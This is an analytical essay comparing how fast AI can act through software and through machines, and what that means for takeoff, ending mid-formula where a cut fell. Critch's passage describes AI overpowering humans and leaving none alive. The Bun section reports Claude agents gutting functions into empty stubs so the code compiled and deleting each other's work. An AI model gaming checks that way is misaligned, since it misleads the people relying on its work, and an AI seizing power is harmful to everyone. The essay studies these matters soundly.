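# How fast AI can act through software and through machines, and what the difference means for takeoff

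## What it means for one channel to be faster than another

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can affect the world through digital or physical channels. A digital channel completes an act by sending data, without any new physical motion, as when the AI writes a program, places a trade or messages a person. A physical channel ends in moving matter, as when the AI steers a robot arm, runs a laboratory instrument, directs a factory or works through human hands.

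A digital act uses equipment that is already in place and running, so nobody has to lift, heat, cut or carry anything before the act is complete. It still involves physical processes, since every computation moves electrons and a message to another continent travels as light through a glass fibre. When an act is complete depends on which result one counts. A payment for a machine part is complete when the bank's records change, so it is digital. Delivering the part is physical, even if a single message started both.

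It is roughly right to say that the digital channel is faster, but that is too vague to use in a forecast. "Faster" can refer to at least four different delays, and a channel can do well on one and badly on another.

### The loop of sensing, deciding and acting

Any system that adjusts its behaviour to events repeats the same loop of sensing, deciding what to do, acting, and sensing again to find out what the action did. This loop is the central idea of control engineering, the discipline behind autopilots and cruise control. *Overview of the Field*, a survey chapter on the discipline, describes a controller that senses how a system is operating, compares that with the desired behaviour, computes a correction from a model of how the system responds, and then actuates the system to apply it. An actuator is a device that turns a signal into motion or force, such as the motor in a robot joint.

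An AI acting through software also follows this loop. A coding agent, meaning an AI that writes and runs programs on its own, reads an error message, chooses a change, edits the file, runs the program again and reads the new output. A robot goes through the same steps, but it observes with a camera and acts with motors.

Delay can enter at every step. The sensor takes time to register an event. The model takes time to turn an observation into an output, which engineers call inference latency. The actuator takes time to produce the intended motion or force after a command reaches it, which is called actuator lag. Finally, the thing acted upon takes time to respond, which is easy to forget because it happens outside the machine. The survey chapter gives the example of a thermostat. The heating plant and the sensor both lag, so a thermostat that kept the heat on until it measured the right temperature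 would overshoot. A good thermostat switches off slightly early, which improves control but doesn't warm the room any faster.

Engineers distinguish feedback, in which a system measures an error and then corrects it, from feedforward, in which it acts on a plan without waiting for a measurement. Threading a needle relies mostly on feedback, while typing a familiar password relies mostly on feedforward. A system with a good model of its surroundings can therefore act for a while without waiting for its sensors. But it can't correct for a surprise until it measures again, so designers usually combine the two methods.

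Loops also sit inside other loops. A robot may correct its grip many times while handling one object, its engineers may revise its program once a week, and its owner may decide once a year whether to buy more robots. Each of these is a loop of sensing, deciding and acting, with its own delay. A single figure for the robot's speed would leave out most of these delays.

### Four measures of speed

A hypothetical robot that loads metal parts into a cutting machine might react in 50 milliseconds, take 40 seconds per part, need a week to learn to load a new kind of part, and belong to a fleet that doubles in a year.

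The 50 milliseconds are the robot's reaction time, the delay between an event and the robot's first response, including sensing, inference and actuator lag. The camera might account for 15 milliseconds, the model for 25 and the motor for 10. Reaction time determines which events the robot can cope with. A part that slips out of its grip falls about a centimetre in 50 milliseconds, so the robot has some chance of catching it. If the reaction time were half a second, the part would fall more than a metre before the robot responded.

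Cycle time is the time needed to finish one unit of work. Here the robot takes 40 seconds to load one part, so it loads 90 parts an hour. Faster reactions would barely shorten the cycle. If the robot has to stop and wait for a fresh reaction 20 times per part, halving the reaction time would save 25 milliseconds each time, or half a second per part, and raise output from 90 parts an hour to 91. The robot spends 39 of the 40 seconds swinging its arm, closing the clamp and waiting for the machine door. Adding a second robot would double output to 180 parts an hour without changing the cycle time, so a customer who wants a single part would still wait 40 seconds for the loading.

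The robot's trial time, the time from trying something to learning whether it worked, is one week. For each new part, the engineers build a fixture, write a program, run a batch and wait for the inspection to show whether the program is any good. If each trial builds on the one before, they can run 52 a year. Ten robots could test ten programs in the same week, which helps a lot if the ideas are independent but much less if each idea depends on how the previous one turned out.

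Doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double, and it means little unless the quantity is specified. In the example, the quantity is the number of robots in the fleet, which grows from 100 to 3,200 in five years. The rate at which factories make robots can behave differently. If a plant makes 100 robots every year, a fleet of 100 grows to 200 in one year but takes two more years to reach 400, and the plant's production rate never doubles. Physical output can grow faster than the fleet, since the same number of robots may produce more as they improve.

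These delays differ greatly in length. One loading cycle lasts as long as 800 reactions, and a week of round-the-clock work holds about 15,000 loading cycles. If an engineer made the robot's reactions ten times quicker, the robot would be much faster by that measure, but the factory's yearly output, its rate of learning and the growth of its fleet would hardly change.

Now suppose the same factory also runs a software agent to handle customers' orders. The numbers are again invented. The agent reasons before it replies, so it takes ten seconds to respond to a message and five minutes to process an order. Its operators can test a change to its instructions against old orders in an hour, and they can double the number of copies in ten minutes if they have spare servers.

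| Measure | What it covers | Loading robot | Ordering agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | From an event to the first response | 50 milliseconds | 10 seconds |
| Cycle time | One finished unit of work | 40 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Trial time | From an attempt to knowing whether it worked | 1 week | 1 hour |
| Doubling time | Twice as many workers | 1 year | 10 minutes |

The robot responds 200 times faster than the agent, but the agent's operators learn from a trial 168 times faster than the robot's. They can also double the number of agents more than 50,000 times faster than the robot's operators can double the number of robots. Whether the physical or the digital channel is faster therefore depends on the measure. Cycle times are hard to compare because loading a part and processing an order are different units of work, so we can infer little from them about which worker is more productive.

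Which of them matters depends on the purpose. Reaction time determines whether a robot can catch a falling part. Cycle time and the number of machines determine whether an order is ready by Friday. A company that wants a product nobody has made before will care mostly about trial time. For an economy-wide change, the long delays probably matter most, although a short delay can add up if it recurs often enough.

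### Actions that mix the channels

Few important actions stay in one channel from start to finish. An email, for example, can start production at a factory. Engineers call systems that join the two channels cyber-physical systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) defines them as smart systems that include "engineered interacting networks of physical and computational components". Its examples include manufacturing, transport, energy and healthcare.

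An AI therefore doesn't need its own body to use the physical channel. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a powerful AI that exists only on computers but can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through them. Such a system might take in information and generate actions at many times human speed, but Amodei adds that the response time of the physical world, or of the software it works with, may still limit it. A digital act can also involve a wait, for instance when a slow program has to finish before anyone can read its result.

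The time a mixed action takes includes every step up to the result that matters. Suppose an AI writes and sends an order for a metal bracket in two seconds, a workshop makes the bracket in five days, and a lorry delivers it in two days. If the AI wrote the order a thousand times faster, the bracket would arrive about two seconds sooner. But if a better design let the workshop make the bracket in one day, it would arrive four days sooner. Thinking can shorten a physical delay by changing the physical work required, but how often it can do so is a separate question from how fast the AI thinks.

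Digital channels also depend on physical ones, because software runs on chips that have to be manufactured. A digital channel can grow very quickly within existing physical capacity, but beyond that its growth depends partly on building more. The ordering agent in the example doubled in ten minutes only because its operators had spare servers. Once those are full, the next doubling has to wait for new chips, buildings and power supplies, and the agent can double only as fast as factories and construction crews can double that capacity.

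### Takeoff and the two explosions

These distinctions bear on long-standing questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and takeoff. AGI is an AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to transforming the world. The research group AI Impacts describes it as going from "a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one", and notes that the exact criteria for whether it has happened are usually ambiguous.

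Writers who agree on the general idea of takeoff speed measure it differently. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the time from human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. He called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. Tom Davidson's summary report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy also uses AI ability, but starts earlier. Its takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when AI could readily automate all of them. Others look at effects outside the computer. The researcher Paul Christiano uses economic output, and Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, uses the pace of progress in physical technology.

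Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* questions whether the growth curve this definition brings to mind is plausible. A reply to the essay objects that this is the wrong curve and offers a simple model instead. In the model, total output is human output, which stays at 1, plus AI output, which triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI output reaches 1, since the total then goes from 2 to 4 as AI output goes from 1 to 3. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81 and the total was about 1.01, so total output almost exactly doubled in the four years before the one-year doubling. That puts this case on the border between slow and fast, even though AI went from about 1% of the economy to 75% in five years.

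In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson separates capabilities takeoff, or how quickly AI's abilities improve around the time of AGI, from impact takeoff, or how quickly AI's effect on a particular domain grows. The full *Takeoff speeds report* explains how the two can differ in speed. Regulation or a shortage of physical equipment could keep very capable systems from changing the economy for a long time. Impact could also grow faster than capabilities if people adopt later systems much more quickly than earlier ones. Anyone forecasting a "fast takeoff" therefore has to specify which kind they mean, because the forecast can be right about what happens inside data centres and wrong about what happens in factories.

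Most of the reasons to expect a quick takeoff of either sort involve two feedback loops. One is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI ever faster because better systems do more of the research that leads to the next systems, which then do it better still.

An industrial explosion is a feedback loop in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), the research institute Forethought measures the loop's speed by how long the number of robots and other physical actuators in the world takes to double.

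The loops depend on different channels. As Forethought points out, a developer that has trained a powerful AI can run many copies of it straight away, while a company with a perfect robot design still has to manufacture the robots. But the loops also help each other, since robots can build chips and power plants for AI, and AI can design better robots. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours argues in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* that without robots, an intelligence explosion would fizzle out once more disembodied intelligence stopped being useful.

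How long that coupling would take to transform the physical world depends on which of the four measures limits progress at each stage, and how far a more capable AI could shorten it. In some cases the limit may be the model's own thinking time, which faster chips and better software can cut. In others it may be the motion of a machine, the wait for an experiment, or the construction of a factory.

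## A mind that runs a thousand times faster than its body

Much of the discussion of AI and speed starts from a thought experiment in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that can do whatever a human mind does, but much faster. The simplest example would be a whole brain emulation running on fast hardware. A whole brain emulation is a computer model of one person's brain, detailed enough to think as that person does. Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* reproduces Bostrom's passage, in which an emulation at 10,000 times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

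To such a mind, the outside world would look nearly still. Bostrom imagines a friend dropping a teacup, and says a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human's would watch it fall for several hours. That is a little too long, since a cup dropped from one metre lands after 0.45 seconds, which would feel like an hour and a quarter. In that time the mind could work out how to save the cup, but it couldn't do it with an ordinary arm, because a human-sized arm takes a few tenths of a second to reach out, about as long as the cup takes to fall, and thinking faster doesn't make the arm lighter or stronger.

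*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, summarises Bostrom's two ways for a fast mind to cope. The mind could be virtual and work mostly with digital objects, which can change about as quickly as it thinks. Or it could be tiny, because small limbs move faster than large ones.

### Why small bodies move faster

A muscle's strength depends on its cross-section, while the mass it has to move depends on volume. If an arm shrinks to a tenth of its length, it keeps a hundredth of its strength but only a thousandth of its mass, so its acceleration is ten times as great. The hand also has only a tenth as far to go. The time needed to cover a distance from rest varies with the square root of distance divided by acceleration. That ratio falls by a factor of 100, so the smaller arm makes the same gesture in a tenth of the time.

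*What can we learn from scaling* derives the same rule by treating a solid object as a bundle of springs. The object's stiffness grows in proportion to its length, and its mass grows with the cube of its length. Its natural frequency of vibration depends on the square root of the ratio of stiffness to mass, so it is inversely proportional to length. If we ignore friction, speed in metres per second is the same at every size, and a small arm finishes a movement sooner only because it travels a shorter distance.

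Real mammals seem to come close to this. Mohamed Thangal and Donelan (2020), in *Scaling of inertial delays in terrestrial mammals*, used published measurements of limbs and muscles to model a leg as a pendulum that muscles swing into a new position after a trip. Across the full range of land mammals, the time for the swing grew as body mass to the power 0.28, and the time to recover from a push grew as mass to the power 0.35. Since mass grows roughly as the cube of length, the two times grew as length to the power 0.84 and 1.05, on either side of simple proportion. Being stronger helped less than being smaller. In a simplified version of the model, doubling the muscle's turning force cut the time by only 30%.

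The rule is less certain at sizes far below a shrew's, which these models don't cover. It also assumes that muscle force scales with cross-sectional area. If force scaled with mass instead, swing time would scale only with the square root of length, and a limb a thousandth as long would swing about 32 times faster, not a thousand times.

### Hanson's millimetre-tall workers

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson applied this reasoning to a society of brain emulations, or "ems". The typical em in his scenario runs at 1,000 times human speed and would find it natural to control a body about a millimetre tall.

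The argument is that a brain should react about as quickly as the limbs it controls can move. A much slower brain loses control of them, while a much faster one uses resources on reactions that the body can't carry out. Small movable parts of the human body have natural periods of a fraction of a second, similar to human reaction times. A mind that runs 1,000 times faster would match a body with periods 1,000 times shorter. Since these periods are proportional to length, the em counterpart of a person 1.7 metres tall would be 1.7 millimetres tall.

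Hanson notes that gravity would seem weaker to such an em and winds stronger. A person who topples from standing height has about 0.6 seconds before hitting the ground. The em, at 1.7 millimetres tall, would fall its own height in 19 milliseconds, but at 1,000 times human speed that feels like 19 seconds, long enough to put out a hand. Wind is more of a problem because the em has a millionth of a person's surface area but only a billionth of the weight, so a breeze pushes it around at least a thousand times more easily.

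If the mind's body moves its limbs at the same speed in metres per second as a person, it walks across a ten-kilometre city in about two hours, which the mind experiences as nearly twelve weeks. Hanson concludes that these ems would find transport across a city very slow and would produce most things locally. Distance would also limit their conversations. A human reaction time of a tenth of a second becomes a tenth of a millisecond, in which light travels 30 kilometres, enough to reach someone 15 kilometres away and return. Hanson therefore puts the greatest distance for a natural meeting in virtual reality at 15 kilometres.

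A smaller body also moves less material. An arm a thousandth as long, carrying loads in proportion to its own mass, moves a billionth as much material per stroke but makes a thousand times as many strokes, so it moves a millionth as much per second. A fast mind would need about a million such arms to build a house as quickly as one ordinary arm could. Hanson's argument about control doesn't settle whether a nanotechnology industry could manufacture that many.

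### Dim light and slow arms

Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018) examines the same mismatch from the computer's side. The title refers to how far computation still is from its physical limits. Sensing and communication are much closer to theirs.

The more often a sensor takes a sample, the fewer photons it collects each time. Suppose a camera pixel receives a million photons a second. At 100 samples a second it gets about 10,000 per sample, with a random variation of about 100 (the square root of the count), or 1%. At 100,000 samples a second it gets about ten, with a variation of about three, so the picture is very noisy. Brighter light helps, and so does a sensor that responds to a broader range of wavelengths. Hanson's millimetre-tall em would be worse off, because an eye a thousandth as wide admits only a millionth of the light. Its glance, a thousandth as long,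 would collect a billionth as many photons as a human glance.

Acting has its own delay, which Sandberg measures in processor cycles, the ticks of the clock that paces a computer's operations. A signal travelling at speed v takes L/v seconds to cross an actuator of length L, and the reply takes as long to come back, so the signals need 2L/v seconds. The actuator also needs time to respond. This time tends to grow with size, so Sandberg writes it as KL, where K is the actuator's sluggishness in seconds per metre. The whole wait is 2L/v + KL seconds. A processor with clock rate f ticks f times a second, so:

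wait in cycles = f(2L/v + KL)

Sandberg's paper divides by f in the formula where it should multiply, apparently by mistake. Dividing would give an answer in seconds squared instead of a number of cycles, and would imply that a faster processor waits fewer cycles for the same arm, which is the opposite of Sandberg's argument.

If a 1-gigahertz processor controls a one-metre robot arm that takes 50 milliseconds to respond, the processor runs through 50 million cycles before the arm responds. Signals in a cable or glass fibre travel at about 200 million metres a second, so the round trip along the arm takes 10 nanoseconds, or 10 cycles, and better wiring would save almost nothing. A processor ten times faster would run through 500 million cycles, and the arm would still take 50 milliseconds. Shrinking the arm would help if its response time fell in proportion to its length. A millimetre-long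 arm would then respond in 50,000 cycles of the original processor, and an arm that responded within a single cycle would be 20 nanometres long, about the size of a very small virus.

Signal delays matter much more in animals, because nerves are slow. *Scale Effects between Body Size and Limb Design in Quadrupedal Mammals* reports that nerves conduct at nearly the same speed in a 5-gram shrew as in a 3,680-kilogram elephant. Signals therefore take longer to travel through a larger animal. This makes animals a useful test of how much an ordinary body would gain from a faster mind.

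*Effects of sensorimotor delays and muscle force capacity limits* (Mohamed Thangal, More and colleagues, 2026) simulates mammals moving a leg forward after a trip. In a one-kilogram animal, 31 milliseconds pass before the muscles act. Including that delay, the response takes about 199 milliseconds if the animal corrects the leg continuously by feedback, but only 62 milliseconds if it makes a preplanned movement at full force. Feedback is slower because a controller working from out-of-date information becomes unstable unless its corrections are gentle, so the animal never uses the full strength of its muscles.

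If every signal delay vanished, the leg would still need about 31 milliseconds to swing, so the animal would respond roughly six times faster than it does with feedback. Faster thinking alone would gain less than that, because part of the initial delay is in the muscles themselves.

### The slow-motion argument

The AI researcher Andrew Critch explains why advanced AI could be dangerous by describing a nearly frozen world. Critch had found that people often ask for a single story of how AI goes wrong, think of a way to prevent that story, and go back to believing there is no risk. So Critch first shows them a slow-motion film in which people barely seem to move, then has them imagine a year in which AI systems all over the world decide and act ten million times faster than humans. For the AI, that year lasts ten million years, and humans are more like plants. People show little regard for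 plants or insects, and Critch suggests that a digital civilisation could easily develop in a way that leaves no humans alive.

A transistor that switches a billion times a second is roughly ten million times faster than a neuron that fires a hundred times a second. That ratio doesn't measure the difference in thinking speed, because a thought takes a great many switches or firings. But the argument works with a much smaller number, since an AI running at 100 times human speed would do a century of human thinking in a year.

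A mind that thinks faster can't necessarily act faster. *Superintelligence 6*, a later guide in the same reading-group series, reports the writer Kevin Kelly's objection that faster thought can't speed up progress very much, because progress will soon be waiting on slower processes. Moving faster also takes more energy. An object's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so a drone flying 100 times faster would have 10,000 times the kinetic energy, which its motors, battery and frame aren't designed for.

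A lot of the delay in physical action arguably comes from people deciding what to do. If a military drone has to wait for an operator to approve each shot, an AI in full control could remove that wait, though the drone would fly no faster. An AI could also hold thousands of conversations at once and get people in many places to do things for it, though they would still work at human speed.

Speed also matters a great deal when there is a deadline. Sandberg gives the example of Japan's earthquake warning system, which stops trains before the shaking reaches them. It became possible once detection, transmission and reaction together took less time than the wave took to arrive. Airbag controllers have to decide whether to deploy the airbag within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash, and dedicated electronics could already do this in the early 1970s. Since then, faster computing has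 mostly made the decision more sophisticated. Extra speed can determine whether a system works at all, but once the system meets its deadline, more speed only allows more thought per action, which is useful only if the sensors have supplied useful information.

Even people who expect AI to think extremely fast accept some physical delay. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that machine superintelligence would likely think at least 10,000 times as fast as humans, but that AIs would still have to spend some time on physical tests and experiments.

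Critch's film therefore makes a good case that AI could out-plan people, but it is a poor guide to how soon AI could overpower them. The scenario mentions a machine for taking humans apart, and the AI would have to build the first one using equipment that runs at normal speed.

### One fast mind or many copies

Today's AI models are not much like the mind in the thought experiment. *Ultra Instinct*, a July 2025 essay from inside the robot maker 1X, put the wait for a large chatbot's first token (a word or piece of a word) at about 500 milliseconds. Voice assistants took 500 to 1,000 milliseconds to respond after a user stopped speaking. The essay estimates that people exchange signals in conversation five to ten times a second and decide where to put their hands and feet about ten times a second. Newer chips may have shortened the chatbot's wait since then, but models that reason before answering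 can take far longer.

A chatbot that takes 500 milliseconds to produce its first word has taken 500 million cycles at 1 gigahertz. A one-metre robot arm that responds in 50 milliseconds could respond ten times in that period, so in this case the body is faster than the mind. Robot developers reduce the delay partly by using smaller, faster models.

Models are much faster once they have started writing. Suppose one produces 100 tokens a second, or about 75 words. That is 30 times the pace of ordinary speech and 270 times the pace of a writer who drafts 1,000 words an hour. If the model writes nine tokens of private reasoning for every token of its answer, its advantage over the writer falls to 27 times. The same model can therefore be slower than a person at reacting and dozens or hundreds of times faster at drafting, but it is still some way from being 1,000 times faster at everything.

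Hanson expects ems to reach such speeds because brains do a huge number of things in parallel. This means that giving an em more processors makes it run faster, as Hanson explained on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show. Hanson's chapter *Scales* estimates how much faster ems could run. A neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second. Even if a computer needed 10,000 switching times to work out whether one neuron fires, the em would run about a million times faster than a person, provided energy and cooling were cheap enough.

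Language models are harder to speed up by adding hardware. A model writes its tokens in order, and each one depends on those before it, so a developer can't use spare chips to work on later tokens before the earlier ones are finished. Extra chips can shorten the work on each token, but with diminishing returns, and they are much more useful for serving more conversations at once. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates that dedicated hardware could run a model like GPT-4 one to two million times faster than a brain, but would need around 2,400 times as much silicon as the model was then using. That figure relies on a rumour about how many chips GPT-4 ran on, so it is rough at best.

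For now, AI's advantage over people comes more from the number of copies than from the speed of each. The difference matters whenever one step depends on another. Sandberg calls the longest chain of dependent steps the critical path, and no number of processors can finish a task faster than that chain allows. Suppose a project takes one worker 1,000 hours, 100 of them on steps that each need the previous result. A thousand copies could do the other 900 hours in 54 minutes, but the project would still take almost 101 hours. A single worker at 1,000 times the speed would finish in one hour.

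*Superintelligence 5* gives a more everyday example. A person sped up tenfold finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching separately find it only a bit sooner than one. The guide suggests that a fast mind can do almost anything at least as well as a comparable group, except that a group may bring more varied knowledge and approaches. Copies of one model would presumably vary less in both than a group of people would.

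Hanson thinks an em economy would grow quickly mainly because factories could make workers as fast as they make other equipment, and also because competition would be stronger and computers more important. He doesn't think the speed of individual ems would be the cause. An em that runs 1,000 times faster costs about 1,000 times as much to run, so a given budget buys about the same total amount of thinking at either speed. Very fast ems are useful mainly where one mind has to keep track of many connected things, as in management and programming.

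Copies also suit ordinary bodies better than one very fast mind does. If a thousand copies ran at about human speed, each with a normal-sized arm, the world wouldn't seem frozen to them, and they wouldn't need millimetre-tall bodies. But a factory would first have to build the thousand arms.

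## Software acting on software: code, markets and networks

A thousand copies of an AI that works on software need no robot arms, because the things they work on are already inside the computer, as they would be for Bostrom's virtual mind.

### The edit-compile-test loop

A coding agent first edits the text of a program. For many languages, it then runs a compiler, which translates the text into instructions for a processor and rejects text that breaks the language's rules. If the code compiles, the agent runs tests, which are small programs that check whether the main program does what it should. A failure usually produces a message giving the file, the line and the kind of error, so the agent has a good idea of what to change.

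If the agent takes 30 seconds to think and edit, and the compiler and tests take another 30, it gets 60 trials an hour, or 1,440 a day. The engineers with the loading robot got 52 trials a year, so they would need almost 28 years to run that many trials, as would a laboratory that waits a week for each result.

Failed trials are also easy to undo in software. Programmers keep their code in a version-control system, which records each set of changes as a "commit" that they can later reverse. A bad edit therefore wastes a minute and some computing. The next trial starts from a clean copy, so a coding agent can reasonably try ideas that will probably fail. If a robot crushes a part, however, someone has to clear up and repair the fixture.

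Its operators can also run many agents at once, each on its own copy of the code. Ten agents would get 14,400 trials a day. When one of them fixes a fault, the others can receive the fix within seconds. These advantages multiply one another, as long as the work can be divided.

The agent still has to wait for the compiler and the tests in each trial. If it thought ten times faster, a trial would take 33 seconds instead of 60, which is less than twice as fast. To shorten trials much further, the operators would have to speed up the compiler and the tests.

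### The port of Bun

In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner ran this loop on Bun, a program he created that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and gets over 22 million downloads a month. Bun was written in the language Zig and had many memory errors of a kind that the compiler for another language, Rust, rejects. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Anthropic's AI model Claude translated all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

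Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, Sumner started the agents on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of the program, one copy wrote the code, two more looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing copies saw the changes without the first copy's reasoning, so they were less likely to accept a mistake because the first copy had justified it.

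At their fastest, the AI agents rewriting Bun in Rust wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. At that rate, the Rust version's roughly 780,000 lines would have taken ten hours. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the translation at about two days, after which nothing worked. The compiler then found about 16,000 errors, or about 250 for each of the 64 agents, which fixed them in about 12 hours.

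Writing the code took a fairly small part of the 11 days, and most of the time went on finding out what was wrong with it. Bun's tests make more than a million separate checks, and because they were in a third language, they worked on the new version without translation. Two days after the first run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Clearing the rest on Windows, macOS and Linux took longer than those two days.

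The agents also interfered with each other's work. Within two minutes of the full start, one copy ran a command that set aside unfinished changes, another brought them back, and a third deleted them, so Sumner had to ban such commands. Some copies got functions to compile by replacing them with empty ones, until Sumner told the reviewers to reject workarounds. The hardware also caused delays. One slow file search could freeze the disk for minutes, some tests took over a minute each, and the machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

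Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, or 33 times as long as the agents took. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Nobody has tested the time estimate with human engineers, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. But even if the engineers had needed only four months, the agents would have been about 11 times faster.

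The task suited them unusually well, though. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, and the tests could check it. A team designing a new product has no such specification or tests. Tests can give an agent feedback in seconds, but only on what they cover, and 19 faults got past a million checks. The team has since fixed them all. In one case, a line of code ran in the version for developers but was missing from the version for users, because it was inside a type of check that Rust removes from finished programs.

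### Trading faster than people can react

Software could act faster than people can follow even before modern AI. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff at the two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, describes what happened.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Some of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, and they soon began passing the contracts back and forth. In one 14-second stretch, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings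 by only about 200, according to official figures quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Each of those trades counted as volume, so the program could sell faster even though few new buyers had appeared.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, found that the E-mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes and rose 6.4% in the next 23. They conclude that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but didn't cause it. The fastest part was much too fast for a person to respond to, with a fall of 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second, according to Duffy's (2010) testimony to the US Senate for the exchange operator CME.

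The exchange's own software then paused trading for five seconds, which only a machine could have done in time. The pause lasted ten times as long as that last fall, so other traders' orders had time to arrive. When trading resumed, the price rose more than 40 points in three minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more pauses of this kind.

Much smaller crashes happen every day. Researchers usually define a "mini flash crash" as a move of at least 0.8% in one direction in the price of a single share within 1.5 seconds. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012) found 18,520 such events between 2006 and 2011, or at least a dozen per trading day. The pattern changed abruptly for crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds and upward spikes shorter than about 950 milliseconds. In the published version, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*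 (2013), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues interpret this change as a shift to a machine-only market, in which people can no longer intervene in real time.

Later work supports the timing more than the explanation. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) found that a single order caused most of the price change in at least 60% of events. This can happen without any machines reacting to one another. If sellers are offering 100 shares at $10.00 and the next offer is at $10.10, an order for 200 shares uses up the first offer and immediately moves the price by 1%, whether a person or a program sent it.

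Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr also point to brief shortages of offers in *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025). They counted 526 events in 100 heavily traded shares in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, but 492 of the 2021 events happened on one day during a trading frenzy. Without that day, the number rose by 84% instead of nearly tripling. So there is good evidence that prices move too fast for people to step in, but much weaker evidence that feedback between machines is the usual reason.

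### A worm that doubled every 8.5 seconds

Software can also multiply faster than people can respond. On 25 January 2003, Slammer, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine), began to spread across the internet. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Infections from an earlier worm, Code Red, had doubled about every 37 minutes.

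Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines. At its initial rate, it would have grown from one machine to that many in a little over 16 doublings, or about two minutes and 20 seconds. It actually took up to ten minutes to reach 90% of the vulnerable machines. Its growth slowed after about three minutes, when parts of the network no longer had enough bandwidth to carry its traffic. It was also running out of machines to infect. Like the ordering agent with its spare servers, the worm could double that quickly only within capacity that people had already built.

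The Slammer worm caused cancelled flights and cash machine failures, even though it carried no code meant to do damage. *Inside the Slammer Worm*, a later article by the same researchers, concludes that it spread too quickly for people to respond effectively. But Microsoft had released a fix around six months earlier, and the worm spread through machines whose owners hadn't installed it.

### Where people set the pace

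In most software projects, a programmer submits a set of changes as a "pull request", a colleague reviews it, and someone merges it into the main program. The team later packages the accumulated changes as a release, and users decide whether to install it. AI has sped up the first step, submitting changes, much more than the others.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 its technology chief had told them to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The average number of pull requests per active developer took ten months to rise from 21.2 a month to 44.3. Developers' output rose by only about 12% when they first used the tools, then grew with practice. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, the researchers attribute a rise of about 46% to AI. They consider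 this closer to an upper bound than to a typical result, because the company had set no limit on AI spending and had many new projects.

The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. At the worst point, the slowest tenth of changes that got written comments from a human reviewer took at least 114 hours from first commit to merging. An agent with a one-minute loop could run over 6,800 trials in that time.

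Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found the same narrowing among more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The gains shrank at each stage:

| Measure of output | Level after adopting AI tools (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
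| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%, but that comparison slightly exaggerates the gap. As Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for fully autonomous agents, which can't release software themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases did.

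To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues estimate how easily AI's output can replace human effort at the next stage. Their figure, an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25, means that it replaces it poorly. In a simplified version of their model, A is the amount of code, H is the human effort spent on reviewing and launching it, and both start at 1 with equal weight:

output = ((A⁻³ + H⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3)

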